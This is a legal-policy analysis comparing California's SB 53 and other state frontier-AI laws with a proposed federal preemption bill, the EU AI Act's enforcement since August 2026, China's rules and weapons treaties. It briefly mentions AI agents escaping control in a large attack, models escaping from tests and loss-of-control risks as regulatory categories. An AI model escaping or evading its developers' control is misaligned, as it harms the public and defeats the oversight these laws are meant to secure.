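The word "new" could cause disputes. A state might argue that it exempts obligations that predate the act, including SB 53's. Developers would reply that "new" means anything beyond the federal rules, and that a ban on enforcing laws must apply to some existing ones. The sponsors clearly intend the developers' reading. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as targets of the clause. But judges don't have to follow a sponsor's summary,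 so Congress should define "new" in the bill.

The table assumes that the sponsors' reading is correct. For the June draft, it relies on published descriptions of that draft's block on laws about AI development.

| State measure | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports | Blocked for three years | Blocked |
| SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers | Unclear | Probably survives |
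| Illinois' yearly audit | Blocked for three years | Blocked |
| AB 1864 on DNA suppliers | Survives | Survives |
| AB 1's embedded evaluators and faster incident reports | Blocked for three years | Blocked |
| AB 1's emergency orders to suspend a model | Probably blocked for three years, at least for training | Unclear |

SB 53 would lose most of its content. The duty to follow a published framework might survive on a literal reading, because the federal clause covers disclosure but not whether a company follows what it discloses. California could then try to enforce the framework that federal law made a company publish. A developer would argue that this adds a second enforcement system to the one Congress designed. SB 53's ban on punishing employees has a better chance of surviving, since it governs how a company treats its staff and does not require disclosure.

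The clause covers any assessment by "a person other than its developer," which clearly includes the Illinois audit. The same part of the clause covers registration, so it would probably also override New York's and Illinois' registers of developers.

The FRONTIER Act would not override AB 1864, because it blocks only obligations on AI developers, and AB 1864 regulates companies that make DNA or synthesizers. Congress could still override AB 1864 through one of the separate bills on DNA synthesis.

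If California enacts AB 1, the FRONTIER Act would block AB 1's rules on evaluators and incident reports. It is less clear whether it would block the emergency orders, because its express preemption clause covers disclosure, audits and incident reports but doesn't mention suspending a model. The federal bill makes its own procedure the only way for federal officials to suspend a model over an imminent catastrophe, but that restriction doesn't apply to states. A developer could still claim conflict preemption, arguing that a state order could undercut the careful federal process Congress had created, with one court in charge. That argument could well succeed, especially if Commerce had examined the same model and decided not to act.

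The bill would let states keep consumer-protection, contract and criminal laws that don't single out AI developers, as well as rules protecting minors. California's lawsuit against OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law could therefore continue, except for any part that depended on a breach of SB 53.

### Gaps in the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws as soon as it took effect, but it would give companies up to a year to publish a framework under the federal rules. In the meantime, a company could drop a promise to test its models for biological risks, and neither California nor the federal government could penalize it for breaking its framework. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that keeps the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

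The clause would also block some state rules on subjects that the federal bill leaves alone. It would bar states from requiring incident reports about any "AI model," while the bill's own reporting duty applies only to frontier models. A state could not require reports about a dangerous biology model trained with a fortieth of the threshold computing, and no federal official would receive them either. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, and so could not extend the reporting duty to models that become dangerous with less training.

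Enforcement could depend heavily on who is in power. The bill lets state attorneys general opt in, receive reports and sue for the federal penalties, a valuable safeguard if the Justice Department loses interest in enforcement. But a state can't sue over the independent assessments while a federal case about the same violation is pending, and it must pause any such case it has already started. A federal attorney general friendly to a company could file a weak case and settle it for a small penalty, leaving the states with nothing to pursue.

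### Letting a federal report count in California

SB 53 includes a way to avoid duplicate reports. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least as strict as California's. A developer that tells Cal OES it will follow the designated federal rules, and then does so, also meets California's reporting duty. If the developer breaks those rules, it also violates SB 53, and the California attorney general can sue.

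If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without its preemption clause, a San Francisco company could report a stolen model once, to the Commerce Department, and California would accept that report. The White House Accord would not qualify as a substitute for state reporting, because as published it requires no incident reports.

This procedure covers incident reports but not frameworks or transparency reports, so it removes only part of the duplication. California can also withdraw its approval if the federal rules become weaker, which it could not do under preemption.

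### One rule, many rules or a federal minimum?

The White House and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want a single national standard. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill would prevent a patchwork of state rules. This is a good argument for the most capable models, because an AI-assisted epidemic would cross state borders, and the federal government has the classified knowledge, intelligence agencies and foreign contacts to deal with one. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but also said it would prefer a federal law.

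Others see states as the only working safeguard until Congress acts. EPIC has opposed every federal preemption move since December 2025. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to the lawyers Weaver and Cease. Illinois' governor, JB Pritzker, made a similar case when he signed his state's law. State laws are indeed the main binding safety rules for frontier developers. But they have not yet been shown to work, since California decided that a large attack by escaped AI agents did not have to be reported.

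A federal minimum that states may exceed is a compromise between these positions. The Clean Air Act works partly this way, since it lets California seek permission to set stricter standards for new cars. In their frontier AI laws, California, New York and Illinois similarly accept federal incident reporting only if it is at least equivalent to their own. The drawback for developers is that the strictest state might in practice set the national rule.

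The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Trump can veto a bill that leaves states too much freedom, and Democrats can refuse to pass one that does little except block state laws. A workable deal would probably give companies one federal set of forms, tests and deadlines for frontier models. States could still enforce those rules and regulate dangerous models that the federal law doesn't cover.

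## How do state rules compare with those of other countries and with weapons treaties?

The European Union's rules for advanced AI models resemble California's but are stricter. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to test a model, order it off the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue. China requires companies to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, though its binding rules are mostly about content. The treaties against biological and chemical weapons bind governments and place no duties directly on AI developers.

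| | California's SB 53 | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm named | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Large-scale harm to health, security, rights or society, with no set number | Mainly harmful content; weapons and loss of control appear in non-binding guidance |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers of general-purpose models, with the strictest duties normally above 10^25 operations | Companies offering generative AI to the public |
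| Main duties | Publish a framework, follow it and report incidents | Test models, reduce risks, secure weights and report incidents | Register the model and pass an assessment before release |
| Who can stop a model | Nobody, under SB 53 | The Commission | Regulators, by withholding approval |

### Which harms and developers the EU covers

Article 55 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 contains the Act's strictest rules for model developers, which apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk." According to the definition in Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a systemic risk comes from a model's most advanced capabilities, can spread at scale, and has a significant effect on the EU market, for example by endangering public health or security.

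The EU's definition of systemic risk has no minimum number of victims. If a model helped someone make a toxin that injured 40 people, the attack would fall short of SB 53's threshold, but European officials could still treat it as evidence of a systemic risk. But a developer can't tell from the EU law how bad a harm has to be to count.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists CBRN incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among these risks. Its cyberattack category also covers attacks that a human directs, unlike the one in SB 53.

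The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The hypothetical model described earlier, trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, would be just under California's threshold but nine times the EU's. The EU also has no revenue test, so a startup with billions from investors and few sales would have the full duties, although smaller companies can give less detail in their reports.

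According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can update the criteria as technology changes. California's Department of Technology can only recommend such changes to the Legislature. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, such as a small one that is unusually capable. But the model must still show "significant generality," so most specialized biology models fall outside both the EU's rules and California's.

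The Commission's 2025 guidelines also specify when a company that alters someone else's model takes on a developer's duties, which SB 53 does not settle. The company generally does so only if altering the model uses more than a third as much computing as the original training did. Airbnb's customer-service version of Qwen would almost certainly fall below that threshold.

The EU's low threshold of 10^25 operations may soon cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. California could face the same problem because AB 1 would adopt the same number, although its heaviest duties would also depend on research spending.

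### How the EU's code treats weapons risks

Article 55 requires developers to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The details are in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part.

The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show the Commission that it complies with the law in another adequate way. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

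Every company that signs the code has to examine four risks, including CBRN attacks, whether or not it thinks they are relevant to its model. The company writes scenarios of how an attack might happen and runs tests that are at least "state-of-the-art." The code's examples of tests include uplift studies with people and tests that use stand-ins for classified material. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

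It must also divide dangerous capabilities into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and forecast when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. When it compares the model with its limits, it must leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that miss some of the model's capabilities.

The company may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This condition resembles the bans on release in SB 1047 and in New York's first bill. However, the company itself defines "acceptable," as it does under SB 53.

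The main difference is that EU officials receive detailed evidence from a company's tests, while California officials receive nothing comparable. The company must justify its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The report includes all the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official with a background in biology could read the model's answers and judge whether they would help someone make a biological weapon.

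Outside evaluators normally take part in the tests, and a company that uses none must explain why. After the release, the company must give some outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, concluded that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices."

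The code sets four deadlines for a first incident report, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

California has the shorter deadline when lives are at imminent risk, at 24 hours. But the EU requires reports on a much broader range of incidents. A single death can qualify, so the EU might require a report on a shooting that a chatbot helped someone plan, while SB 53 would not require one.

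### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed its separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. It did not postpone enforcement for general-purpose models.

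高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that the European Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, order corrective measures, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. These powers apply wherever the company has its headquarters, and refusing a request for information can itself bring a fine, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

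The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. For the San Francisco company with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $60 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent incidents, including how many there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission does not appear to have fined a company or removed a model yet.

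The Hugging Face hack shows how the two systems differ. California officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, according to a headline linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI's notice arrived after its public announcement.

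The act may not cover models that escape from a test, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out. The doubt probably comes from the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. At least one model in the hack was unreleased. But Article 55 requires developers to address risks from a model's development, and the code covers a model's whole life. The Commission has the better argument for a model close to release, but a company could keep an experimental model in-house for years and claim that the act doesn't apply. SB 53 is clearer because it explicitly covers risks from internal use.

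The AI Office also has a small staff for its job. In July, its AI safety team had 38 people, though the code's lead drafters had wanted 100, and another 34 people worked on regulation and compliance. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes, argues that the EU still relies on companies' own declarations for the most demanding duties, and asks it to build the capacity to check them.

Politics could make the Commission cautious too. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price." California doesn't have to worry about tariffs when it sues an American company, but it has its own reasons to fear losing the company.

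### One release under two laws

Suppose the San Francisco company has signed the EU's code and releases its new model in Europe and California on the same day in March 2028.

| Event | EU | California | Can one document serve both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training will pass the threshold | Notify the Commission within two weeks | No duty | No |
| Company adopts its framework | Send the full text to the AI Office within five business days | Publish it, with redactions if needed | Mostly |
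| Model goes on sale | Send the AI Office a Model Report | Publish a transparency report | No, but both can use the same tests |
| Company uses the model internally | Describe the use in the Model Report | Summarize risk assessments, normally every three months | No |
| A thief takes the weights and nobody is hurt | Report within five days | No duty | No |

The framework is the easiest document to use for both California and the EU. California's ten topics overlap heavily with the code's and include how the developer uses international standards. METR (2025) drafted a model framework that marks which passages come from the code. A company could add California's topics to a document like that, then keep a full version for the AI Office and publish a redacted one.

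The reports on the model are harder to combine. The EU's Model Report has to contain samples from weapons tests, so publishing it could help an attacker. A California transparency report would give the AI Office far too little information. The company can run one set of tests and write two reports, which should cost little compared with the tests. European officials therefore learn more than Californian ones. The public learns more from California's law, because the EU's code requires companies to publish summaries only where necessary.

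If a company's published framework says that it will not release a model with unacceptable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, as the EU's code requires, breaking that promise also violates California's SB 53. The California attorney general could then seek a penalty even if the European Commission did nothing.

Incident reports can't be shared in the same way, because SB 53 lets Cal OES accept equivalent federal reports but not European ones.

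### China

China has regulated generative AI since 2023, earlier than the EU or any US state. Its Interim Measures require a company to register its model and pass a security assessment before releasing a public AI service that could influence opinion or mobilize people, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). No US state has this power over releases. But Chinese regulators use the assessment mainly to check matters such as discrimination, individual rights and whether the model upholds "core socialist values," not whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

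China's clearest official statement of concern about AI and weapons is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and the country's cyber emergency center updated in September 2025. It warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, because a model could absorb this knowledge in training and pass it on to people who could not otherwise get it. The framework also recognizes that open-source models can be misused. Because it is guidance, companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

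Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also made a voluntary pledge in December 2024 to assess models before release. A survey by the consultancy Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results.

On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Zhang and colleagues had urged regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and frameworks much like those in California. Such a law could matter more to Californians than most state bills, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and California has little power over their developers. To do so, it would have to cover weights that companies post for download as well as chatbots they run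 in China.

### British testing and the Seoul commitments

The United Kingdom relies on expertise instead of legal duties. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models with developers' cooperation, but it can't compel access or block a release. The EU code's drafters cited it as an example to follow because it had hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, speeding up recruitment and paying far more than governments usually do. If AB 1 passes, California would need to compete for the same people, with the advantage that many of them already live there.

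At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risks, and not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. When Zhang and colleagues wrote, eight of the 20 had not published a framework, including all three Chinese companies. The commitments have no penalties, so a company that publishes a framework can later weaken it. California and the EU have turned part of the Seoul commitments into law, but only the EU's code keeps the condition that a company must not proceed when it finds the risk unacceptable.

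### What the weapons treaties require

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids governments from developing, producing or keeping biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification. Governments also may not help others acquire such weapons, and they must take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent them on their own territory. The convention has no inspectors, and talks on a system to verify compliance collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

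The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is much stronger. It requires governments to declare and destroy their chemical weapons, accept international inspections and pass criminal laws that bind people under their jurisdiction. It also bars governments from helping anyone, "in any way," to do what it prohibits.

Both conventions were designed mainly for governments, so in 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 to deal with terrorists and other private groups. It requires every UN member to outlaw attempts by such groups to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to secure the materials involved through measures such as border checks and export controls. Unlike SB 53, the resolution doesn't cover radiological weapons.

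A general-purpose AI model fits poorly into these rules because it contains no pathogen or nerve agent and nearly everyone uses it for peaceful purposes. The diplomats who wrote the rules were thinking of laboratories, factories and smugglers, and they left each government to decide how to control private companies. A government could reasonably regulate AI developers as part of its duty to prevent biological weapons, but the convention does not specifically require tests of chatbots. Resolution 1540 comes a little closer because it covers technology that people could use to design a weapon, but countries would still have to agree on whether a model's answers count as such technology.

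AB 1864 fits the treaties better than the frontier laws do, because it controls a physical material that someone could use in a weapon. A state doesn't need a treaty to pass such a law. In 2014, the US Supreme Court overturned a woman's conviction under the federal chemical weapons law for putting irritants on a rival's door and mailbox. The Court held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover such a local crime, which states could punish themselves.

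### Limits on states in foreign affairs

The U.S. Constitution forbids states from making treaties, so California could not join an AI treaty with the EU. States also need Congress's consent for some binding agreements with foreign governments. They have more freedom to cooperate informally or to coordinate their own rules with a foreign government's. In 2020, a federal judge upheld California's arrangement with Quebec to link their markets for carbon emission permits.

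Courts can also strike down a state law that interferes with the president's foreign policy. In 2003, the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The law required only disclosure, like much of SB 53, but it conflicted with the approach the president had taken in agreements with European governments. If a president agreed with China to keep certain AI incidents secret, a company might cite the 2003 decision to challenge a state rule that made it publish them. The White House Accord doesn't create this problem because the president made it with companies, not with another country.

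SB 53 is fairly safe from legal challenge because it treats developers alike wherever they are based. A state ban on Chinese models, justified by opposition to China's government, would be much easier to challenge.

### Do state laws spread good practice or divide it?

Zhang and colleagues see the rules in Europe, California and New York as signs of a growing international consensus. All of these rules require companies to say in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and how they would respond. The trend began before the states acted. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, the Seoul commitments followed eight months later, and the EU published its code two months before Newsom signed SB 53.

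Several leading AI developers are based in California, so their frameworks are enforceable under California law even when the customer is in another country. This gives the state more influence abroad than SB 53 has had as a model for legislation, since there is little evidence so far that other countries have copied it.

The argument that state laws make international practice less uniform is strongest for incident reports, because a developer that loses control of a model once could have to meet a European deadline as well as deadlines in three states. Testing is the most expensive part of compliance, but one thorough program can meet every jurisdiction's requirements.

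Differences between companies are a bigger problem than differences between laws. Anterola and colleagues point out that all the frontier companies adopted the Seoul commitments, yet their thresholds vary in scope, detail and the risks they cover. Only nine of the 12 published policies that METR compared included capability thresholds. Laws that let each company choose its own threshold produce similar documents but not similar levels of safety. California and the EU could each adopt the same minimum test for biological weapons capability, which would do more for safety than identical reporting forms.

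The EU is also seeking a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and hopes that Trump's losses in the November elections will make one easier to reach. Only the federal government could sign it for the United States. In the meantime, California could amend SB 53 to let Cal OES accept a copy of a company's report to the EU's AI Office in place of a separate one, when the European rule is at least as strict. Companies would have one less report to write in an emergency, and California would receive reports of stolen model weights, which its own law doesn't currently require.
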